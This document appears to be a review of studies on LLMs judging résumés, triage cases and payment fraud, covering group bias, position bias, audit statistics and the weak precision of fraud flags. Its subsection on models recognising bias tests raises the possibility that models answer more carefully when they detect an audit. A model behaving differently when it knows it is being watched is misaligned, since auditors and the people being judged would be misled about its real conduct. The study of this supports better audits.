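Roy and colleagues also tested whether a candidate's name affected the score. They made 80 versions of each résumé with Indian first names and surnames. Some surnames were associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, and the others were not. They found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting between the two sets of résumés.

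Individual scores could still differ sharply. With two qualifications removed from an IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, on opposite sides of its cutoff of 73. For the orthopaedic surgeon's job, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave "Rahul Damor" 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70. In both cases the surname from the protected groups got the lower score. Nemotron-3-Ultra did the reverse, giving 78 to "Sneha Yadav", whose surname the study associates with reserved status, and 55 to "Sneha Jha". Both names in each pair had received the same score on the baseline résumé.

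The researchers picked out these pairs after seeing the results, so they are extreme cases from a large set, and some of the gap may be ordinary variation between calls. Even so, differences that cancel out across a group can still determine whether an individual applicant, such as the one given 55, gets an interview.

A parallel test with 400 first names covered White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian men and women. It found no significant differences for three of the models but 29 for Nemotron-3-Ultra. On one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, that model's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. Both are well above its cutoff of 56, so a pass mark would treat the two groups alike, but a ranking by score would put the South Asian women ahead. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary of "little or no bias" in any model.

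### What the usual remedies achieve

The simplest protection against position bias is to show each pair in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins twice. This turns many wrong choices into unresolved cases. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would leave many pairs unresolved, because each picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when that résumé came first, so they could judge fewer than half of the pairs correctly in both orders. The number of calls also rises quickly with the number of applicants. A pool of 100 contains 4,950 pairs and needs 9,900 calls. A list of ten has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so an employer could try only a random sample of them.

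Researchers disagree about what an unresolved pair means. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presents evidence that models use position to express indifference when they have to choose, in which case counting the pair as a tie loses no information. Yin and colleagues argue that position can also override a real preference. In their example, a model assigns applicant A a value of 5.0 and B a value of 5.1, and whoever is listed first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, the first applicant always wins, so the two look equal. With random noise added, B wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second, an average of 62.5%, which reveals the preference for B. They therefore suggest asking many times at a higher temperature, in both orders. In one of their résumé pairs, this showed that the model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one applicant as the other.

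Allowing ties takes fewer resources but works unevenly. Vohra and Ravikiran let five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, give applications equal ranks. The models tied every set of applications with identical qualifications and none of the sets in which quality varied. Applicants who are close but unequal are harder to judge. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to a simple comparison of summaries, verdicts disagreed more often between the two presentation orders in six of eight settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet in the setting that placed the article first, its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%.

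Allowing ties worked better when each judge assessed the summaries on four separate criteria and wrote an analysis before choosing. Together, the analysis and the "equal" option cut disagreement by 44–65% compared with judging the same criteria without either. But the judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, and called a tie both times in 51–67%. A recruiter using this method would get fewer arbitrary verdicts but would have to break many ties.

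Averaging repeated calls reduces random variation and leaves systematic error untouched. If a judge's scores are off by a constant *b* and vary from call to call with standard deviation *s*, the typical error of an average over *k* independent calls is

√(*b*² + *s*²/*k*)

With *b* = 15 and *s* = 6, averaging nine calls reduces the typical error only from 16.2 points to 15.1. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this pattern in essay scoring, where each judge was consistently too harsh or too lenient in its own way. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), averaging more calls did not improve decisions made at a fixed cutoff of 6. Agreement with the ground truth stayed at about 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Majority votes have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found that five votes from their smallest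 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Averaging is still worthwhile for applicants close to the cutoff, whose result might otherwise depend on a single run.

When a model's errors are systematic, the employer needs a new cutoff, and Roy and colleagues recommend a small pilot study for each job. An employer could take résumés that meet every requirement, remove one requirement at a time, score each version repeatedly and look for a cutoff that separates the original résumés from the altered ones. If the scores overlap too much, no cutoff will work and the employer needs a different format or model. The pilot has to use the same prompt, layout and model version as the live system, and the employer has to repeat it when any of them changes.

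## Differences by race, gender and other group membership

In a paired audit, auditors submit files that are identical except for one detail, such as the name, and compare the verdicts. Social scientists have run these tests on human employers for decades, and their results give a baseline for LLM judges.

### How human employers respond to names

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They gave each résumé a distinctively White or Black name at random, so the two groups had equally good résumés on average. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for White applicants and by 0.5 points for Black applicants, and the latter increase could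 be due to chance.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, starting in 2019. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. They contacted men and women equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

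The racial gap also varied between companies. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. An applicant ignored by one of these companies may do better elsewhere. But if many employers used the same model with the same prompt, the applicant would face the same bias at each of them.

### Fourteen models and one changed name

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the field experiments to language models. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each of 14 models read one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview.

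In most pairs, the model gives both applicants the same answer. The pairs that reveal a gap are the discordant ones, in which it advances one applicant and rejects the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, produced 1,396 discordant pairs. It advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 of them and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap in selection rates is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

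McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a split. If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 practically rules out chance. The conclusion held when the researchers accounted for four pairs sharing each job advertisement.

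The next table shows seven of the models. The last two columns give the group each model favoured and the size of the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Share advanced | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
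| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | No clear gap | Women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

No model from 2024 or later clearly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast favoured them by about 0.4 points, but in a test of 14 models, results that weak could be due to chance. The other four showed no clear gap.

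The gender comparison covered 48,048 pairs and 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the other 12 models favoured women, seven of those ten by less than one point. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model that is now outdated.

When Castleman and colleagues forced LLMs to choose between people, the models mostly favoured the same groups. Older audits found bias in different directions. Vohra and Ravikiran list some from 2023 and 2024 that found favouritism towards women and minorities, and others that found penalties for minority applicants.

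Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align models with human values first reversed an earlier bias in favour of White names and then, as the methods matured, brought the models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. But like Castleman and colleagues' experiment, the study compares only finished models, so it does not isolate the effect of alignment, and GPT-3.5-turbo is its only model from before the reversal. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, also does not fit the suggested move towards neutral, because it has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

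The paper's results should be read with caution for two reasons. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is about equal to the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues report for human employers, but the paper describes it as larger because it puts the human gap at 1.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B also advanced 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and the paper does not explain this difference, even though both tests used the same prompt and job advertisements.

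Many verdicts can also change even when the average gap is small. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs (7% of the total), but the differences went against Black and White names almost equally often. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between calls, because Gao and colleagues treated temperature 0 as fully repeatable and reported no repeated runs. Roy and colleagues likewise found large differences between individual Indian surnames but no gap between groups.

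### A study that found no clear gap

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran published a study with a different result. They tested whether Martin Lukk's finding about charitable aid also applied to hiring, lending and emergency triage, in which hospital staff sort patients by urgency. Lukk had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of these claimants when ranking requests side by side.

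Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 12 basic applications in each of three fields and tested each application with 40 names chosen to suggest White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked them in sets of four.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. At the usual 5% significance level, about two of 36 comparisons would look significant by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce each result, from smallest to largest. It then accepts every result up to the last one that satisfies

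*p*(*k*) ≤ (*k* ÷ 36) × 0.05

where *k* is the result's place in the order. None of the 36 satisfied it.

Black applicants' hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). In lending, the difference was 0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074). Either result would have been significant in a study that made only one comparison. Both differences are in the same direction as those for most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' study.

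A study can also miss a disparity because its methods are too weak. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and tested whether their analysis detected them. It estimated a large disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were close, but their margins of error included zero. The analysis can therefore detect moderate disparities but could miss ones as small as those in dispute.

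Equivalence tests gave stronger evidence. An ordinary test looks for evidence that a gap differs from zero. An equivalence test looks for evidence that the gap is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand, which requires both ends of

estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

to fall inside the margin. For hiring rankings, the difference between Black and White applicants was 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, so the range runs from about −0.036 to 0.052. The margin was 0.067 positions, the largest ranking gap in the charity study, so the test rules out a gap of that size.

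The table below shows what the results exclude for Black applicants compared with White ones, averaged over the five models.

| Format | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1–5 | Excludes a gap of 0.090 points | Excludes a gap of 0.090 points | Excludes a gap of 0.090 points |
| Yes or no | 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2 percentage points | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Ranking of four | Excludes a gap of 0.067 positions | Could miss a gap below 0.132 positions | Could miss a gap below 0.232 positions |

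The margins come from the charity study, so a gap within them is smaller than the one published there but could still be harmful. The researchers disclose that they collected most of their hiring rankings after seeing that the first batch was too imprecise. Their study does not rule out smaller gaps, gaps in a single model, or ranking gaps in lending and triage. It provides little evidence about rankings that forbid ties, because every ranking request allowed them.

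The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the main runs wherever the provider allowed it. When they switched it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black applicants in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. This small exploratory check suggests that the gap may be even smaller when models reason first.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that detects a bias test might answer more carefully than it would in real use. Vohra and Ravikiran started a new session, showed models the requests they had received earlier, and asked what the purpose had been. When four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, they called 89% of these requests fairness or bias tests.

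The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so their equal ranks for identical applications may not reflect an effort to hide a preference. They described 89% of the hobby and neighbourhood requests as bias tests too. The experiment can't show whether the models gave equal ranks because they classified the requests as tests or because the applications were equal.

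To disguise the test, the researchers ranked applications of varying quality and rotated the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. Models describing these requests in their own words called only 2% of them bias tests. The figure rose to 70% when models chose from a list of options, but the list itself evidently suggested the answer, since they also chose it for 74% of similar sets in which all the names came from one group. An auditor who used only the multiple-choice question would greatly overestimate how often models recognise a disguised test.

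When applications were shown one at a time, no model's output identified the task as a bias test unprompted. Gao and colleagues also showed applications this way, so recognition of the test probably did not affect their results much, although most of their models were different.

Applicants listed first had a small advantage of 0.11 positions in the disguised rankings, equivalent to moving up one place in about one of every nine rankings. This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic gap. The effect of position was at least comparable to that of race or gender, but the margin of error is too wide to establish that it was larger.

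The study also shows that an audit can easily create a false gap. In one side test, the schedule that matched names to applications assigned weaker applications to Black names than to White ones. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants, which shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared both groups on the same applications.

### Why both studies can be right

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found that recent models either lean slightly towards Black applicants or show no clear difference, and neither found a recent model that clearly favours White applicants.

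Sample size explains part of the remaining difference. Vohra and Ravikiran had 120 yes-or-no hiring decisions per model for each race, so a gap of one percentage point would be about one application. Gao and colleagues had 24,024, enough to detect such a gap easily. Qwen3.5-397B, the only model in both studies, favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points in the larger study. In the smaller study, its ratings also favoured Black names, but by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

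But sample size can't be the whole explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for yes-or-no hiring decisions, averaged over all five models, excludes a one-point gap. The measured gap was 0.2 points, which corresponds to one decision out of 600 for each race, and the narrow interval suggests that names almost never changed the answer. The range of applications probably matters too. A name can change a decision only if the application is close to the model's threshold, and a set of 12 may contain few such applications. Gao and colleagues' pairs covered thousands of jobs, and the two applicants received different answers in 2% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model.

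The two studies also used different prompts and models. Gao and colleagues gave each model a job advertisement and told it to act as a hiring manager, while Vohra and Ravikiran gave a minimal instruction and asked for only a number. Several of the models in the larger study were small, cheap versions. The widest race gap came from one of the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no gap. An employer can't infer from either study how its own model and prompt will treat borderline applicants.

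### Unequal selection and unequal errors

A judge can treat groups equally when measured by selection rates but unequally when measured by error rates, or the reverse. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs, and 500 of those in group A and 300 of those in group B are qualified. The table shows what two judges might do.

| Judge | Group | Qualified and advanced | Unqualified and advanced | Selection rate |
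|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 50% |
| First | B | 270 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 34% |
| Second | A | 400 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 40% |
| Second | B | 300 of 300 | 100 of 700 | 40% |

In both groups, the first judge wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and wrongly advances 10% of unqualified ones. Its selection rates differ only because a larger share of group A is qualified. The second judge selects the same share of each group, but it wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in group A and none in group B.

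An employer can calculate selection rates from its own records, but to calculate error rates it also needs to know who was actually qualified. If past discrimination affected who got the relevant degree or experience, people may disagree about whether an LLM judge's results are fair.

In a paired audit, both applicants have the same qualifications, so if the model advances one and rejects the other, one of the verdicts must be wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo therefore made at least 1,396 mistakes in Gao and colleagues' test. Each mistake was either rejecting an applicant who deserved an interview or advancing one who didn't. The audit can't show which was more common because it has no ground truth for who deserved an interview.

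### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is the US test that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as suspect. The ratio can be written in terms of the gap between the two selection rates:

impact ratio = lower rate ÷ higher rate = 1 − (gap ÷ higher rate)

A gap therefore passes if it is no more than a fifth of the higher rate. For example, a gap of two percentage points passes only if the higher rate is at least 10%. The two rates for each model below are approximate because Gao and colleagues rounded the overall share that each model advanced.

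| Who decided | Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Chicago employers, 2001–02 | 9.65% (White names) | 6.45% (Black names) | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| Large US companies, from 2019 | 25.1% (White names) | 23.0% (Black names) | 2.1 points | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92% (White names) | 90% (Black names) | 2.1 points | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28% (women) | 22% (men) | 5.8 points | 0.79 |

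GPT-3.5-turbo passes comfortably because it advanced nearly everyone. But it rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so a Black-named applicant was about a quarter more likely to be rejected. That gap of 2.12 percentage points means 2,120 fewer interviews for every 100,000 applications from people with Black names than for the same number from people with White names.

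The rule is a rough screen for large differences. It can miss a small bias that affects many people, and it can flag a small pool because of one or two decisions. If an employer interviews four of 20 men and three of 20 women, the ratio is 0.75, but one more woman would make it 1. Employers need a significance test as well as the ratio.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Its official status is now in doubt, though the ratio remains a useful statistic. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's agenda projected a final withdrawal of parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Daily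 Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers could still be liable for policies that disproportionately harm a protected group.

### Fields that correlate with group membership

A record can still indicate a person's group membership after names are removed. A neighbourhood, insurer or income band can correlate with race, and researchers call such a field a proxy. A proxy may also carry information about the case, so a judge that uses it is not necessarily wrong. To tell whether it is, an auditor needs to know how much weight the field deserves.

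Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, tested how models weigh such fields, using simulated patients whose true medical risk the researchers set. In each request, a model chose which of two patients to treat first. Some fields always predicted risk. Others, called proxies here, varied with a hidden group label, and the researchers controlled whether they also predicted risk. The models also saw 80 example patients with their risk scores.

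The researchers then replaced one patient's proxy values with those the same patient would have had in the other group, and measured how much this changed the probability that the model chose that patient. For comparison, they made the same replacements in a linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples.

When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's choices did not change on average, but the language models' choices changed by 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. These models gave substantial weight to fields that had no predictive value, and so treated the two groups differently without being given the group label.

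The researchers then made the proxies increasingly predictive. The regression's reliance on them rose from zero to 23 points, but the language models' reliance barely changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's effect was 24 points when the proxies predicted nothing and 21 points when the regression's effect was 23, so it was far too large in the first case and about right in the second. An audit that recorded only whether the verdict changed would not distinguish the two cases.

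Part of the problem was that models treated the values as a scale. When the researchers converted the useless proxies to labels from "level 1" to "level 4", Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices shifted by 8.6 points. With arbitrary two-letter codes for the same categories, the shift was −1.5 points, indistinguishable from zero. The other three models also relied more on the ordered labels, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash's difference could be due to chance. Auditors could therefore sensibly start with ordered fields such as income bands and area deprivation scores.

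LLM judges can give too much weight to unordered categories, such as a patient's insurer. In a separate test on real hospital records, researchers changed the insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. Their scoring rule justified a shift of about 10 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's choice shifted by 40. When they replaced insurers and admission sources with values typical of another racial group, under a rule that gave these fields no weight, the average effect was only 0.2 points.

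These experiments concern medical priority, and an LLM that judges résumés may weigh fields differently. Accuracy in the experiments did not consistently rise or fall with reliance on the proxies, so it is a poor indicator of this kind of error.

### Gender and age in emergency triage

Stating a person's gender in a file gives a stronger signal than a name does. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used records from a Boston emergency department to create 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions. The two descriptions in each pair differed in the patient's stated gender and first name. Five models assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

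As in McNemar's test, the researchers compared only the pairs with different verdicts. They divided the number in which the female version received the less urgent level by the number in which the male version did, so a ratio of 1 means no overall difference by gender. The ratio was 2.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.34 for Gemini 3 Flash, so both tended to treat the same symptoms as less urgent in women. Nemotron-3-Super leaned slightly the other way, at 0.92, and the results for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral Small 3.2 were compatible with 1.

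Some subgroups show larger differences than the averages. For chest pain, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini 3 Flash's ratio rose with age, from 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 to 2.13 for those over 65. DeepSeek-V3.1's ratio was 2.79 for Hispanic patients and 1.92 for Black patients. Many of these subgroups are small, so their figures are less certain than the overall ratios.

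The share of pairs with different verdicts ranged from 10% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 44% for Nemotron-3-Super, but it is harder to interpret than the ratios. When the researchers removed name, age and gender, Nemotron-3-Super's share rose to 64%, even though the two versions then differed little or not at all, so much of its variation is probably noise. The ratios are better evidence of bias because random noise should affect men and women equally.

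Removing these demographic details helped with the two models that disadvantaged women. Gemini 3 Flash's share of differing verdicts fell from 11.7% to 0.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1's share stayed at about 12%, but its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00. However, age can matter medically, and agreement with the hospital's triage levels declined for all five models. Instructing the models to ignore demographics was less reliable. It reduced Gemini 3 Flash's ratio to 1.10 but left DeepSeek-V3.1's at 2.12, and it roughly tripled or quadrupled the share of differing verdicts for Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-4.1 Nano.

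Changing a patient's gender changed the urgency levels DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned, but a common fairness check would not have revealed this bias. The check tests whether an urgency level predicts hospital admission equally well for men and women, and here it nearly did. Among patients given the same level, the shares of men and women admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### Age, disability and dialect

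Kline and colleagues found that human employers contacted applicants over 40 less often, by 0.6 percentage points. The age differences in *EQUITRIAGE* are not comparable, because Young and Matthews changed the patient's gender within each age group but not the patient's age.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of characteristics by adding signals of gender, age, place of residence, language or disability to invented résumés, using 100 basic applicants and five jobs. Changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the researchers' limits for every characteristic. Measures of rank stability and ranking quality gave some borderline results, including one for neutral résumés with no added signal. This is weak evidence about LLM judges, because the tested system ranked résumés by how similar their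 text was to the job description and did not ask a language model for a verdict. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

Dialect can reveal group membership in any file that contains a person's own writing. Work from 2024 by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Vohra and Ravikiran, found that models responded more favorably to an explicit mention of race than to the same information conveyed through dialect. Those models are now old, but if newer ones behave the same way, a judge could pass every name-based bias test and still treat people differently because of how they write.

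## Flagging fraud and money laundering in transactions

Payment records consist mostly of numbers and codes, so software has to turn them into text before an LLM judge can read them. An online order may become a plain list of fields and values. In *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models real orders from a Chinese payment company in this form. The fields included the recipient's name, the items and amount, the card type, the delivery address, the distance between that address and the buyer's internet connection, and earlier orders with the same card, email or phone number. The researchers prompted the model to list signs of risk and signs of trust, weigh them, and answer true or false.

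The text describing a transaction can leave out information the model needs to interpret it. IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online card payments, has 434 columns, many with anonymised names, so a prompt may contain entries such as "C13: 0.000". Clearly named fields are also hard to weigh, since a distance of 500 km between the buyer and the delivery address may be normal for one merchant and alarming for another. Lin and colleagues think the main weakness of general-purpose models is that they can identify a relevant signal but not how much weight it should get. A prompt without past cases also gives the model no information about how rare fraud is.

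Money laundering adds another difficulty because the evidence is often spread over many transfers. The judge may have to notice that one account paid 20 others, all of which then paid the same recipient. In text, those payments are scattered through a list of account numbers and amounts that can be hundreds of lines long.

### The conventional alternative

The usual alternative to an LLM judge is a gradient-boosted decision tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small yes-or-no flowcharts, each trained on past payments to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The model learns which combinations of amount, time and account history predict fraud from the outcomes of those payments, so nobody has to explain what a field means.

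XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are common packages for building these models. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) attributes their popularity to speed and strong performance on large volumes of payments. The models can score a transaction within tens of milliseconds, while a language model usually needs a second or more. They also return a finely graded score, so a bank whose analysts can review 500 alerts a day can send them the 500 highest-scoring transactions, which it couldn't pick out from yes-or-no verdicts alone. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) notes that fraud teams often care about precision at a fixed number of alerts.

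Some designs therefore use a conventional model instead of a language model to score each payment. One paper uses a language model to explain why two payments received different scores. In *SAGE*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) use language models to write and improve the code of a fraud classifier.

### Models that flag almost everything

*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on simulated bank transfers. The first of its two test sets had about a million transfers, of which 0.123% were illicit. Judging every transfer would have cost too much, so the researchers kept all 1,251 illicit transfers and 2,502 of the honest ones.

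They corrected for the missing honest transfers with weights. If the sample keeps one in 470 honest transfers of a certain kind, each one that the judge wrongly flags counts as 470 false positives:

estimated precision = illicit transfers flagged ÷ (illicit transfers flagged + sum of the weights of honest transfers flagged)

Without examples in the prompt, six of the seven models flagged between 97.8% and 100% of the illicit transfers. Their precision, however, was only 1.00 to 1.01 times the base rate. This ratio has a simple meaning:

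precision ÷ base rate = sensitivity ÷ share of all transfers flagged

A ratio of 1 means the judge flags illicit transfers no more often than transfers in general. Flagging every transfer would also give a ratio of 1. Adding examples to the prompt did not help much, and the ratio stayed between 0.94 and 1.03 for every combination of model and prompt. At a precision of about 0.12%, a bank would investigate roughly 800 honest transfers for each illicit one.

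A pair of boosted-tree models reached 84.8% precision on the same data but found only 56.8% of the illicit transfers. In the second test set, where laundering was rarer, they reached 60.2% precision and found 18.8% of the illicit transfers. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test labels to choose the thresholds. Conventional models also miss many illicit transfers, but enough of their flags are correct to justify an analyst's review.

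The enriched sample would have hidden the language models' weakness. A third of its transfers are illicit, so a program that flags every transfer gets the following results.

| Measure | Enriched sample | All transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 33.3% | 0.123% |
| F1 | 50% | 0.25% |

F1 is 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). An F1 of 50% could look like the score of a mediocre but working detector.

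A smaller test of stronger models shows the same effect. Nitarach and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro 198 cases, of which 176 were illicit. With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 88.8% precision and 94.9% sensitivity. Flagging every case would have given 88.9% precision, and the model's figures imply that it flagged 21 of the 22 honest cases. With a stricter prompt, which required specific evidence before a flag, it flagged 10 of the 22, but its sensitivity fell to 71.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged one honest case with the stricter prompt but found only 23.3% of the illicit ones. These false-positive rates are very rough because the test included only 22 honest cases.

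The researchers disclose a serious flaw in their main experiment. The prompts never marked which transfer the model was supposed to judge, and 324 of the 3,753 prompts left that transfer out. A model could only judge whether the surrounding network of payments looked suspicious. When the researchers counted only the prompts that contained the transfer, still unmarked, the models flagged 61% to 97% of the honest transfers. The researchers have released corrected prompts but have not reported new results. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that this set-up fails, but weaker evidence of how well the models could do with a better one.

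The written explanations did little to help catch wrong verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B flagged one legitimate transfer because the network had a "dominant hub" that paid many accounts, a description that also fits an employer paying wages. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Nitarach and colleagues checked whether the text named network features, laundering patterns and supporting signs. It did so for 84.5% of correct verdicts and 56.2% of wrong ones, so an analyst could easily believe a false flag because its explanation used the right terms.

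The researchers also tried sending the language models a selection of transfers that the trees had cleared. The best combination raised F1 from 68.1% to 87.3%. Flagging every transfer in that selection, without using a language model, also gave 87.3%. The researchers relied on the true answers to make the selection, and no bank would have those.

### Real card orders

Lin and colleagues used real data and a clear target. Their test set contained 5,000 orders from the first half of 2024, of which the card-issuing banks had identified 480 (9.6%) as fraudulent. The first four models in the table are general-purpose models from 2025.

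| Model | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | Precision ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0% | 27.6% | 10.0% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.5% | 19.7% | 10.8% | 1.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 29.7% | 9.9% | 1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.7% | 47.1% | 9.7% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for fraud | 84.4% | 79.4% | 10.2% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on past orders | 42.5% | 10.0% | 31.2% | 3.25 |

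The four general-purpose models flagged a smaller share of cases than the models in the laundering test, which flagged nearly everything. But they flagged honest orders almost as often as fraudulent ones, so the merchant could learn very little from a flag.

Training on outcomes helped far more than using a larger model. The researchers trained the models on 4,900 earlier orders with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Most of the reward came from matching the bank's label. The main effect on Qwen3-8B was far fewer false flags. Versions trained with the experts' fixed list of warning signs and instructions to answer briefly reached only 12% to 13% precision, so the list did not replace what the other versions had learned.

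Even after training, more than two-thirds of the model's flags were wrong. The study didn't test a boosted-tree model, so it can't show whether a conventional system would have done better on these orders. Training also made some explanations worse. Another language model checked them for invented facts, and the share that passed fell by 46.7 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, although its verdicts improved.

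### A customer's own history

A customer's past payments can supply some of the context that a single payment lacks. In September 2026, researchers reported a test that replayed 16,140 payments from a company's production system, 5% of them fraudulent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was shown only the current payment, it trailed a CatBoost model by 8.0 percentage points in precision and 21.6 points in sensitivity. When the prompt also included up to 15 of the customer's recent payments, Claude trailed by 0.9 points in precision but led by 5.0 points in sensitivity.

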